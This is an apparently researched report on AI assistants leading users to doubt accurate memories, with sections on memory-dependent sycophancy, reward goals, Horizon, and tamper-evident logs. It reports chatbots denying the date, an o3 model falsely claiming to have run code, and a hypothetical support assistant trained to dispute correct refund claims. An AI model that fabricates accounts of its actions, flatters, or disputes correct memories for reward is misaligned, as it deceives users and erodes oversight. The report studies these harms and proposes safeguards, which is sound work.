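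Other tests show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, put a user's mistaken memory before factual questions, such as a recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56 to 40 percent. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median failure rate of 97 percent across 18 models, but they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure describes hard cases, not ordinary use.

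*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories to test whether memory of a user makes models more agreeable. Thirty-eight students talked to a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 requests each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's history. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

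For most users, a more agreeable assistant will repeat what they already believe, even when a record such as a client's email contradicts it. Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, warn that sycophancy can make users "increasingly confident in their misconceptions". Applied to memory, this effect would make users more confident in false memories, which is the opposite of unwarranted doubt.

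### A five-day trial with real users

Unlike those tests of what models say, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a chatbot, and 992 people completed the trial. One version had access to earlier sessions, another had the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the participant. Participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

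Personalization had little effect. People who used the version with memory felt no closer to it than people who used the impersonal version. In a test of over-reliance, they did not accept more of its impossible suggestions (d = 0.05). They accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined than the other participants to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations.

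The measure closest to trust in oneself was self-efficacy, a person's general belief that they can deal with what comes up. It was slightly lower in the memory group, but not significantly so (d = −0.09, p = 0.23). The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation to a very small rise. Five days of personalization therefore probably had no large effect on self-efficacy, but the study could have missed a small one.

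Repeated use mattered more than personalization. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session. In the impersonal and memory groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes can't be compared with changes in people who didn't use one. If they are real, they could affect what happens when a user and an assistant later disagree about a date, because a user who thinks more highly of the assistant and asks other people less has fewer ways to discover that the assistant is wrong.

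Akbulut and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells personalized assistants, but they registered their main analyses in advance. The chatbots gave advice, a task that did not particularly call for disputing what participants remembered. The trial shows that a chatbot's memory of its users has little effect on them by itself over five days. It does not show how users would be affected if a chatbot contradicted them.

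### Changing what a person recalls

A system could also influence someone's view of the past by choosing what to remind them of, without contradicting anything. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models this with a person who applies Bayes' rule to what they can recall. A persuader, such as an advertiser, makes favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder, and the person knows this and adjusts for it.

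Suppose someone has stayed at a hotel once and is deciding whether it is good. Good hotels provide a pleasant stay 80 percent of the time, bad hotels 20 percent, and at the outset the two kinds are equally likely. Advertising ensures that the person would recall a pleasant stay with probability 0.9 and an unpleasant one with probability 0.3. If the person recalls nothing, the probability that the hotel is good is

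P = (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) / [(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7)] = 0.22 / 0.80 = 27.5 percent

Without the advertising, recalling nothing would have left the probability at 50 percent. The campaign backfires here because a pleasant stay, if there had been one, would probably have come to mind. Averaged across all possible outcomes, the person's belief stays at 50 percent whatever the advertiser does. But Leung shows that strong enough manipulation can make people with many memories of the subject nearly certain of the wrong answer.

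An assistant that chooses which old messages and photos to show has some of this power. Its users may not know how it chooses, and if they don't, they cannot make the correction that protects the average in Leung's model. They could also infer too much from a missing reminder, as they might when a call recap leaves out a decision.

The model doesn't cover doubt about a memory that does come to mind, such as the user's memory of 14 March. Leung's decision-maker takes every recalled signal as genuine and worries only about missing ones.

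### Which goals would reward doubt

None of the recommender studies measured whether users came to doubt their own memory, and the mechanism they describe doesn't necessarily apply to such doubt. A recommender benefits from shifting a user's tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. For the same mechanism to make users doubt their memory, a system would have to benefit from that doubt.

Approval seldom provides that gain because it mostly rewards agreeing with the user, as research on sycophancy has found. The booking task suggests an exception, since approval rewarded hiding the assistant's failures when users disliked hearing about them.

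Other goals more directly reward an assistant for making users doubt their memory or records. A company might score a support assistant on closing complaints or avoiding refunds. A developer might penalise an assistant whenever it contradicts its earlier answers, which could teach it never to appear mistaken. The table shows the behaviour each goal is likely to favour when a user and an assistant disagree about the past.

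| What earns reward | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's immediate approval | Give way | Give way |
| Agreement with an independent source | Give way | Hold firm and show the source |
| Closing complaints without a refund | Dispute the memory if admitting the error would cost money | Hold firm |
| Never appearing mistaken | Dispute the memory | Hold firm |

An assistant with either of the last two goals behaves well whenever the user is wrong, so it would score well on a test that checks only whether it resists false claims. The harm appears only in disputes where the user is right, and an evaluator needs an independent record to identify those.

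A variant of the gossip example shows how a system might gain from wearing a person down. Suppose a support assistant scores 1 for a complaint that closes without a refund, 0 for a refund and −1 for a complaint that the customer takes further. A customer correctly remembers that the assistant promised a refund. The assistant can grant it or reply that the records show no such promise. If 40 percent of customers accept this reply and the rest take the complaint further, denying the promise scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. A system that considers only the immediate score would therefore grant the refund, which scores 0.

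Suppose that each customer returns with another valid complaint. If the first denial has made them less sure of their memory, perhaps 70 percent will accept a second one, which scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The score doesn't depend on who was right, so denying both promises scores 0.2 in total, while paying both scores 0. The change in customers' trust in their own memory raises the score here, as the change in the taste for gossip did in the earlier example.

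A system might also learn which users to contradict. In the second study by Scoboria and colleagues, students' first responses to a dispute predicted their later ones, so a system could learn a good deal from one dispute about how a customer will react to the next. The model that singled out 2 percent of its users had learned from similar clues.

This argument has several weak points. The 60 percent of customers who take the first complaint further may win, which would give them good reason to trust their memory more. Others may have the promise in writing or decide that the company is dishonest, and losing these customers could cost the company more than the refund. A system could also close complaints in easier ways, such as quoting a rule or asking for another form, without mentioning anyone's memory. It would learn to make customers doubt themselves only if that worked better than these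 alternatives, and nobody knows whether it does. Users have reported assistants that defended false statements, but these reports rarely include what the developer had rewarded.

### How to test the argument

Researchers could start with Williams and colleagues' method. They would give simulated customers true and false memories of earlier conversations, and give the assistant records that are sometimes wrong. They would then train copies of the same model, each for a different goal: approval, closed complaints, consistency with earlier answers, or agreement with an independent record. If the argument is right, the copies trained for closed complaints and consistency will dispute more correct memories than the copy trained for approval. If all the copies mostly agree with the customer, or if those trained to close complaints rely on delay and paperwork, the argument is wrong or at least unimportant.

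The researchers should count replies that dispute one memory, such as "There is no record of that promise," separately from replies that cast doubt on customers' memory in general, such as "customers often misremember these conversations." A system that benefits from lasting doubt would probably use the second kind more often, especially early in a long relationship with a customer.

Another comparison follows from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. Researchers could train a second copy of the assistant with simulated customers whose trust in their own memory stays fixed, whatever the assistant says. If the ordinary copy disputes correct memories more often than the fixed-trust copy, it has learned to benefit from lowering trust. If the two behave alike, the denials bring an immediate benefit and any lasting doubt is a side effect.

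Simulated customers can show what a system learns to say, but finding out whether people would come to doubt themselves requires human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, in experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. A study of memory could take the same approach with disputes over small, harmless promises made in an earlier session, asking participants before and after each dispute how much they trust their memory. It would need to include disputes in which the participant is wrong, so that warranted doubt does not count as harm.

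Companies could run a simpler check on support assistants already in use. They could take a random sample of closed complaints, use the original messages to establish who was right, and calculate how often the assistant had disputed a customer's correct claim. Comparing that rate before and after a change in the assistant's targets would show whether the new targets had increased it.

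## Reports from systems in use

A British public inquiry has examined how the Post Office trusted its Horizon accounting software in disputes with people who were right. Horizon was not AI, but it led to the largest documented case of people confronted with false computer records. Reports about AI assistants are newer, and most concern a single user.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Subpostmasters run local branches on the Post Office's behalf. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay it. Faults in the software could produce a shortfall when no money was missing.

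The BBC's *Post Office* reports that more than 900 people were prosecuted. One was Peter Holmes, who managed a branch in Newcastle where auditors reported £46,000 missing. A court convicted him in 2010, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021, six years after he died.

Subpostmasters differed in how much reason they had to trust their own bookkeeping over Horizon's. Carol Edmondson told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that she had studied accountancy and maths, worked in a wages office and taken on her first post office in 1984, long before Horizon. Colleen Ingham, who ran a branch in County Durham from 2002 to 2016, considered her Horizon training completely inadequate, according to a summary of her statement read to the inquiry. Someone in Ingham's position could reasonably suspect that she had made mistakes, even if she thought she had been careful.

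People can be distressed by an accusation, or pay a shortfall, without doubting themselves. Another witness at the same hearing called what had happened 20 years earlier "a dark secret I feel that I have to hide", but people can hide an accusation they know is false. A subpostmaster might pay a shortfall because they suspect they made a mistake or because they fear a trial. Similarly, some students in the laboratory may have signed false confessions only to comply.

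A simple calculation shows why an honest subpostmaster might take the blame for a shortfall. Suppose that in any month the subpostmaster's own mistake has a 2 percent chance of causing a shortfall and the software has a 1 percent chance. If theft is ruled out and the two never coincide, the probability that a shortfall is the subpostmaster's mistake is 2/3. Now suppose the Post Office assures the subpostmaster that the software fails only once in 10,000 months. If the subpostmaster believes this, the probability rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0001), or 99.5 percent, even though they have no new evidence from the branch's books or about their own work.

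Figures from many branches would have pointed to a fault in the system. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (the BBC's figure is for prosecutions) and only 90 in the 11 years before, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could see this rise, but a subpostmaster with one branch's figures could not. The inquiry concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that the system had faults. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that they instead "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

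### The presumption that computers work properly

A change in English law in 1999 made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Computer Weekly explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its records. After the change, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

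A defendant could in principle supply that evidence, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that doing so became "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". Subpostmasters were not computer experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate a fault. In the earlier formula, the presumption set the record's reliability close to 1, and the person with the least access to the system had to prove otherwise.

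The presumption probably affected self-doubt only indirectly, if at all. It was a rule for courts, and few subpostmasters are likely to have thought of it when a balance came up short. But it made convictions easier to obtain, which would have made any threat of prosecution more forceful. People outside a case could also take a guilty verdict as independent confirmation that Horizon was right, even though the court might have presumed its accuracy without testing it.

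Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024. The presumption has been slower to reform. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, warned that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" can do harm. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a supporter of immediate reform called the consultation "a backward step" because the proposed alternative had already worked in English courts.

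The call for evidence has closed. It is unclear whether the government has decided what should replace the presumption, which may well still apply in late 2026. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report doesn't settle this because it covers the human impact and compensation, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Reviews of old cases are also unfinished. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, and its review of those cases was behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

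Changing the law would not stop people from making the same assumption informally. For example, a client might take an AI-written calendar entry as proof of a deadline without asking how the entry got there.

### Chatbots that disputed the date or invented their actions

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out two months earlier. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. It also demanded an apology from the user.

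In November 2025, a newer model, Google's Gemini 3, similarly denied that the year was 2025, according to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access to it. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of trying to trick it with fakes. He then realised that its search tool was off. Once he turned it on, the model found the correct date and apologised.

These exchanges show that a chatbot can treat genuine evidence as forged rather than correct a mistake. They do not show anyone losing confidence, since neither user had any reason to doubt what year it was. The user with the deadline would be in a weaker position than Karpathy, because a search engine can confirm the year but not what the client agreed in a private conversation.

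Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that a model could also claim to have done things it had not done. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes tests of an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one exchange, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and said it had tested that number. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error and maintained that it had found a real prime but could no longer recover it.

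The system discarded the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which Transluce's researchers suggest is part of the problem. When a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and could make up a plausible account. The user had not seen the supposed calculation, so they had no memory of it to doubt. But the same behaviour would matter after an assistant had edited a calendar, because a confident "no" to "Did you change this date?" would be poor evidence that the user had typed the date.

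### Users who blamed the chatbot

For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI about times when a chatbot forgot something personal. Eleven described at least one such occasion, and most were annoyed or frustrated. None reported doubting their own memory.

Some of the chatbots contradicted what users had told them. One user had built a long role-play around a visit to a park, and the chatbot later claimed never to have been there. Another had been in a minor car crash and told ChatGPT which of the two cars was theirs, but it kept writing a letter in defence of the other driver, even after the user repeated the correction. A third described themselves as introverted but received advice for someone who likes to go out a lot. This user took the mistake as a "reality check" about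 how little the system knew.

The users had good reason to be sure of themselves. One said that errors about their own description stood out "because I know that's wrong... because it's me". It is easier to doubt a date from a call several weeks ago than to doubt whether one is shy or which car one was driving.

The recruitment also made self-doubt less likely to appear, because Danisan looked for people whose chatbot had forgotten something important. Someone who told a chatbot about a deadline, was told they hadn't, and concluded "I must never have mentioned it" would not think the chatbot had forgotten anything, so they would have no reason to volunteer. The interviews show that frequent users can firmly reject a chatbot's version of events, but not that they usually do.

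A model can have a note of an earlier conversation in its prompt and still answer that it remembers nothing. The user sees only the answer, so they cannot tell whether the note is missing or the model failed to use it.

### A couple who doubted a real conversation

The AI case closest to the harm this report covers comes from *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, a newspaper column by Lewis Liu, the founder of an AI company. Liu describes drafting an email to his son's teacher after he and his wife had met her. They had discussed the boy's maths, *War and Peace*, British and American teaching methods, and AI in education. Liu asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar and tighten the language, but it told him that he was highlighting the wrong details and rewrote the whole email.

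Liu put off sending the new version for a few days, then forwarded it to his wife. She told him at once that it did not reflect their conversation at all. He sent her the chat log, and she began to question her memory too. They spent two more days going over what they had discussed with the teacher. "We started imagining we were hallucinating or remembering things incorrectly," he writes. In the end he corrected a few errors in his original draft and sent that.

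ChatGPT had no record of the meeting and, in Liu's account, never directly denied that it had taken place. It offered a more conventional email and confidently explained why his was wrong. Liu says he assumed that its answer reflected the wisdom of the masses and concluded that "ChatGPT must be right, and I must be wrong". He thus treated advice on how to write to teachers as evidence about a conversation. The advice had little bearing on that, since an unusual conversation can still have happened.

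A second witness should normally protect an accurate memory, and Liu's wife did so until she read the chatbot's reasoning. After that, both witnesses had been exposed to the same source, so their shared doubt was no longer independent evidence that their memories were wrong. The first draft was more useful evidence because Liu had written it before ChatGPT became involved, and the couple could also have asked the teacher.

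This is a single first-person account, written for a column that argues for relying more on human thinking. Liu may have been unsure about the email's tone from the start, and retelling the story could have turned that hesitation into doubt about the meeting. His explanation that the unusual mix of topics pushed the model towards generic text is a guess.

### What individual cases can establish

If Liu's account is accurate, this single case is enough to show that two educated adults, one of them an AI specialist, can come to doubt a recent event they both attended. The Bing and Gemini exchanges show that chatbots have rejected correct information and good evidence.

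Such cases cannot show how often this happens, for the same reasons that the complaints on Reddit cannot. Absurd cases are also more likely to become public. People shared the Bing exchange widely because it was absurd, but they have less reason to share one in which a chatbot gets a private deadline wrong by a week.

Individual cases, such as reports of delusions linked to chatbots, are also weak evidence about causes. Harrison Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes two men whose wives came to believe in spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. The men compared notes and realised that both crises had begun around 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Later that month, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its chief executive admitted was too flattering. The timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes, or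 show what would have happened to these women without either.

In most of these reports, the chatbot agreed with the user and elaborated on their beliefs, so the reports are mainly evidence about overconfidence in false beliefs. But a chatbot that recalls details of someone's childhood may seem to understand them, which could make it harder to disbelieve whether or not it agrees with them.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

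Estimating how often a problem occurs requires a sample of conversations that nobody picked for being memorable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs that the assistant could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with its own, or act for them in ways that did not reflect their values. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked with summaries.

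The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In severe cases, the assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. The main mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already thought, followed by precise claims about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought confirmation and built on it, and seldom tested what the assistant told them.

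None of the study's main categories captures doubt about one's own memory. The table shows how the nearest ones relate to it.

| Category | What it covers | Relation to doubting an accurate memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant endorses or supplies false beliefs | Includes a false denial only if the rater can tell that it is false |
| Authority projection | The user places the assistant's judgment above their own | Could make the user more likely to accept a contradiction |
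| Reliance and dependency | The user has trouble functioning without the assistant | Could follow from lost trust in one's memory, or have other causes |

Sharma and colleagues note that dependency can indicate "diminished trust in one's own judgment", but they treat it as a condition that may increase other harms. Their definition of disempowerment also concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so a user who remembers a date correctly but has come to doubt their memory in general might not count as disempowered until that doubt leads to a false belief or a decision they would regret.

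Adding a category would solve only part of the problem. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so if a user wrote "You told me the 14th last week" and the assistant denied it, the transcript would not show who was right. The initial filter also removed purely technical uses, which might include routine calendar edits. Researchers could still count how often users write something like "maybe I'm misremembering" right after an assistant contradicts them, but the count would include healthy doubt and miss people who accept the assistant's version without expressing any doubt.

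The reported rates are uncertain. The AI rater came within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a severe case as moderate would still count as within one level. If the rater wrongly marked 4 in every 10,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.076 percent rated severe. But the filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the reported rates too low.

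In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them. Most of these users continued to believe what the assistant had confirmed. In another 0.018 percent, users took actions that did not reflect their own values, such as sending messages the assistant had written. Some of these users wrote afterwards that they should have listened to their own intuition. They had put the assistant's judgment above their own, and their regret suggests that they trusted themselves more after seeing the result.

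In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the people who chose to give ratings had changed. A user who likes having their beliefs confirmed may give a thumbs up, but it is unclear how someone would rate a conversation that made them doubt an accurate memory.

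### Denial as a privacy threat

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) extends LINDDUN, an established catalogue that engineers use to look for privacy problems in a system's design. The team analysed an imagined chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own employment data. In one example, the chatbot tells an employee that their holiday is approved and later denies having said so, "effectively 'gaslighting' the employee" about whether the conversation happened.

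The denial is a hypothetical example, which the catalogue places in a new entry, "Interference with personal decision making", together with chatbots that echo users' biases or push them towards drastic decisions. That label fits the holiday case poorly, because the chatbot interferes more with the employee's ability to establish what it told them than with a decision.

The deadline case would fall under several entries. A new entry on fabrication covers false personal data that people treat as accurate, such as the wrong date in the calendar. Others cover how hard it is to find and correct information an AI system has made up. An engineer who worked through these entries one by one might fix the calendar and the stored memory without asking whether the user could prove what they originally said.

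The team then applied the extended catalogue to a second system, an AI assistant that performs tasks across a user's apps and keeps personal memories. They identified 98 threats, nine of which relied on the new entries, and found no need to add more entries. The exercise tested whether experts thought the catalogue covered enough, and did not measure how often the threats occur.

LINDDUN treats some records as privacy threats, because a stored log can prevent people from denying what they asked or said. An employee may not want their employer to keep every question they ask a chatbot about sick leave. But the same employee needs a record to prove that the chatbot approved their holiday. If only the employer holds the log, the employee loses privacy and may still be unable to use the log in a dispute.

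## Logs that the user holds and the assistant cannot change

The user who remembers 14 March, like the employee with the disputed holiday, needs a record that neither the assistant nor its operator could have altered. A paper notebook would do, because the assistant can't edit it as it can a digital calendar. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how inventors use lab notebooks to prove when they had an idea. Numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove an entry without leaving marks, and a notary who regularly stamps the notebook acts as an outside witness.

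Someone can change a digital file without leaving any marks. An append-only log is a digital substitute for the notebook. People or programs can add entries to it, and although the log doesn't prevent them from tampering with earlier entries, anyone who checks it properly will detect the change.

### Linking each entry to the one before

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

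To link the entries, the log software hashes each one together with its time and the hash of the previous entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), time_i, entry_i)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy fingerprint, the last three digits of 17p + 31t + 101d. Here p is the previous fingerprint (0 for the first entry), t is the day in February when the user wrote the entry, and d is the day in March that the entry mentions.

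| Written | Entry | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint if the second entry says 21 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | The client proposes 21 March | 183 | 183 |
| 5 February | The client settles on 14 March | 680 | 387 |
| 9 February | The client sets a review call for 7 March | 546 | 565 |

The second fingerprint, for example, comes from 17 × 183 + 31 × 5 + 101 × 14 = 4,680.

Suppose an assistant changes the second entry to 21 March and leaves everything else alone. Anyone who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 387 instead of the stored 680. If the assistant replaces 680 with 387, the second entry passes the check but the third one fails, because its fingerprint should now be 565. Each repair makes the next entry fail, so the assistant would have to recalculate every fingerprint from the second entry to the end of the log.

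The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could reword an entry until its fingerprint matched the original. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for this to work.

### Why the chain needs an outside witness

An assistant that controls the whole file can recalculate the fingerprints. The resulting log, with the fingerprints 183, 387 and 565, would be just as consistent as the original. Only someone who had kept the number 546 somewhere else could tell that the log had changed.

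The user therefore has to keep the latest hash where the assistant can't reach it, such as on paper or with a friend. One hash protects the whole log up to that point because it depends on every earlier entry. If the user saves the latest hash each evening, an assistant that takes over the file can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the previous evening.

A hash on a piece of paper may satisfy the user, but a client or an employer could suspect that the user rebuilt the log and wrote down a new hash. Haber and Stornetta designed a timestamping service for this problem. The customer sends it only the hash of a document, so the service never sees the text. The service adds the date and time, digitally signs the result, and returns it. Signing requires a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to produce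 new signatures.

A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta link the certificates like entries in a log. Each certificate includes information from the one before, and the service tells each customer who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its certificate among those that other customers already hold. Post-dating it would require details of requests that have not arrived yet. A sceptic can contact the neighbouring customers and compare their certificates. The service could then cheat only by inventing a chain of customers longer than the sceptic is willing to check.

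Their second design needs no central service. The document's hash selects, effectively at random, the other users who must sign and date it. If half of all users were willing to lie and each document needed 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion (2^40) versions of the document to find one whose hash selected only liars.

Even with genuine timestamps, a user could keep two logs, one with the 14th and one with the 21st, have both timestamped, and later show only the convenient one. A witness can make this harder by accepting only one log from each user and checking that every new hash continues from the previous one.

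Recording everything routinely also helps. Haber and Stornetta point out that people often can't know, when they create a document, whether anyone will later have a reason to change it. On 5 February, the user had no reason to expect a dispute about the deadline. An entry from that day is therefore more convincing if it comes from a log of every client call than if it comes from a log of only the points the user expected to argue about.

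### Checking one entry among a million

Someone who holds only the latest hash in a simple chain must recalculate every link after an entry to confirm that the entry is part of the log, which becomes slow when there are millions of entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of an 80-million-event log, where a chain might require 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is present. The paper's prototype needed three kilobytes.

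The saving comes from a Merkle tree, in which the software combines hashes in pairs. With four entries, it hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f. Hashing e and f together gives the root, a single hash that depends on all four entries.

To prove that the second entry is in the tree, the user shows the entry and two hashes, a and f. The checker hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get e, combines e and f, and compares the result with the known root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, about 20 hashes are enough to check one entry among a million.

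The user can also prove what one entry contained without showing the rest of the log. But hashing alone does not hide a short, predictable sentence. Someone who receives the hash of "The deadline is 14 March" could hash the same sentence with every date in March and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. The user reveals that number only when proving the entry.

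Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest, so they require proof that a particular entry is in the log and proof that the current version contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Without the second proof, a provider could show the user a log containing the 14th one week and a different log containing the 21st the next, and could still prove that each entry was in its log.

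Logs of this kind already protect ordinary web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. If a certificate authority issues that certificate to the wrong party, an impostor may be able to pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public append-only logs, built on Merkle trees, so that others can notice the mistake. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), a standard from the internet standards body IETF, states that the logs let interested parties detect wrongly issued certificates but do not prevent them from being issued. Anyone with a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log includes it. According to the standard, the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

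Certificate Transparency shows that the technique works on a large scale, but certificates are public and conversations with an assistant usually aren't. A personal version would have to publish only hashes. Outsiders could then confirm that the log had not changed, but only the user could recognise a wrong entry, such as a false deadline.

### Proving what the assistant said

Suppose the user's own log includes the line "Assistant confirms 14 March". The line can help the user decide whether to trust their memory, because they know whether they copied it faithfully. The company behind the assistant can't be sure of that, because the user could have invented the line, and a timestamp would prove only when it was written.

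A transcript signed by the company solves this problem. If the company signed an exchange on 5 February in which the user gave the 14th and the assistant confirmed it, the assistant's later "You never told me that" contradicts the company's signed record. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add such signatures to existing AI services. The provider attaches to each answer a signed object that ties the answer to the user's request. A user can also require a signature, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

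Many people reach a model through another company's app, which may add instructions or edit the reply. Guan's design covers this by having each trusted intermediary sign a receipt for its changes. The signatures prove where an answer came from and that it has not changed since, but not that the answer is true, that there were no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced it. For the last of these, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes trusted computers that issue certificates showing which program produced an output from a given input.

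Signing each answer separately also lets the user show the conversation from 5 February and leave out a later one in which they reported a new date. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by covering the whole account. Each question and answer forms one link in a chain. The ends of the chains go into a Merkle tree for each conversation, and the roots of those trees go into another tree for the account. Both the user and the company sign the final root.

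Users can edit a question or ask for another answer, which leaves several versions of the same conversation. VCT keeps every version, so a user can't present one of several answers as the only one. The user's phone and laptop also compare the roots the company has signed. If the company has shown them incompatible histories, its signatures are evidence of that.

In VCT, the full text stays on the company's servers, and the user's devices need to keep only the latest signed root and some keys. If the company lost or altered the text, the user could prove that something was wrong but not what the assistant had originally said. To settle a dispute about the deadline, the user would also need their own copy of the transcript.

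### Keeping the assistant out of the log

An assistant with access to all the user's files could delete the log, or rebuild it before the user saved the latest hash. Restricting the assistant to adding entries would prevent it from altering earlier entries, but not from adding a false line such as "The client has moved the deadline to 21 March". Every hash would be correct, and the line would look as reliable as the rest.

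The safer arrangement is a separate recording program with permissions that the assistant lacks. The assistant would send every request to change a calendar or a contract through this recorder, which would save the old text, the new text, the time and the fact that the assistant made the change, then pass the request on. The assistant could read the log when answering a question but couldn't write to it or choose whose name appeared beside an entry.

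*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a suitable standard for such a record. If anyone, including the AI agent or its operator, later denies that an action took place, misstates its inputs or outputs, or moves it to another point in the sequence, a checker should be able to find the altered entry. The standard applies to what the recorder saved at the time, because running the same model again may produce a different answer. The user therefore can't settle a dispute by asking the assistant to repeat what it did.

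The recorder also has to be separate from the assistant because the assistant's description of what it did may be wrong. Slides for the IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* identify the problem that the output an agent shows "is not proof of what it did". For example, an agent with permission only to read files might still change some without mentioning it.

The user's private key needs the same protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the result. Existing methods can provide the first, but the second remains an open problem. If the assistant can sign with the user's key, a valid signature on the change to 21 March shows only that something on the user's device signed it. The signature could then look like proof that the user agreed to a change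 they never saw, which is more persuasive than a plain calendar entry.

### What users can get in 2026

Ordinary products offer some of this protection. Xing and colleagues point out that people can easily forge screenshots and edit exported text, and that shared chat links often open pages the company can change. An export is still worth keeping, because the user holds it and can save its hash on the same day. But it starts as the company's version, so it is most useful if the user makes it before a dispute.

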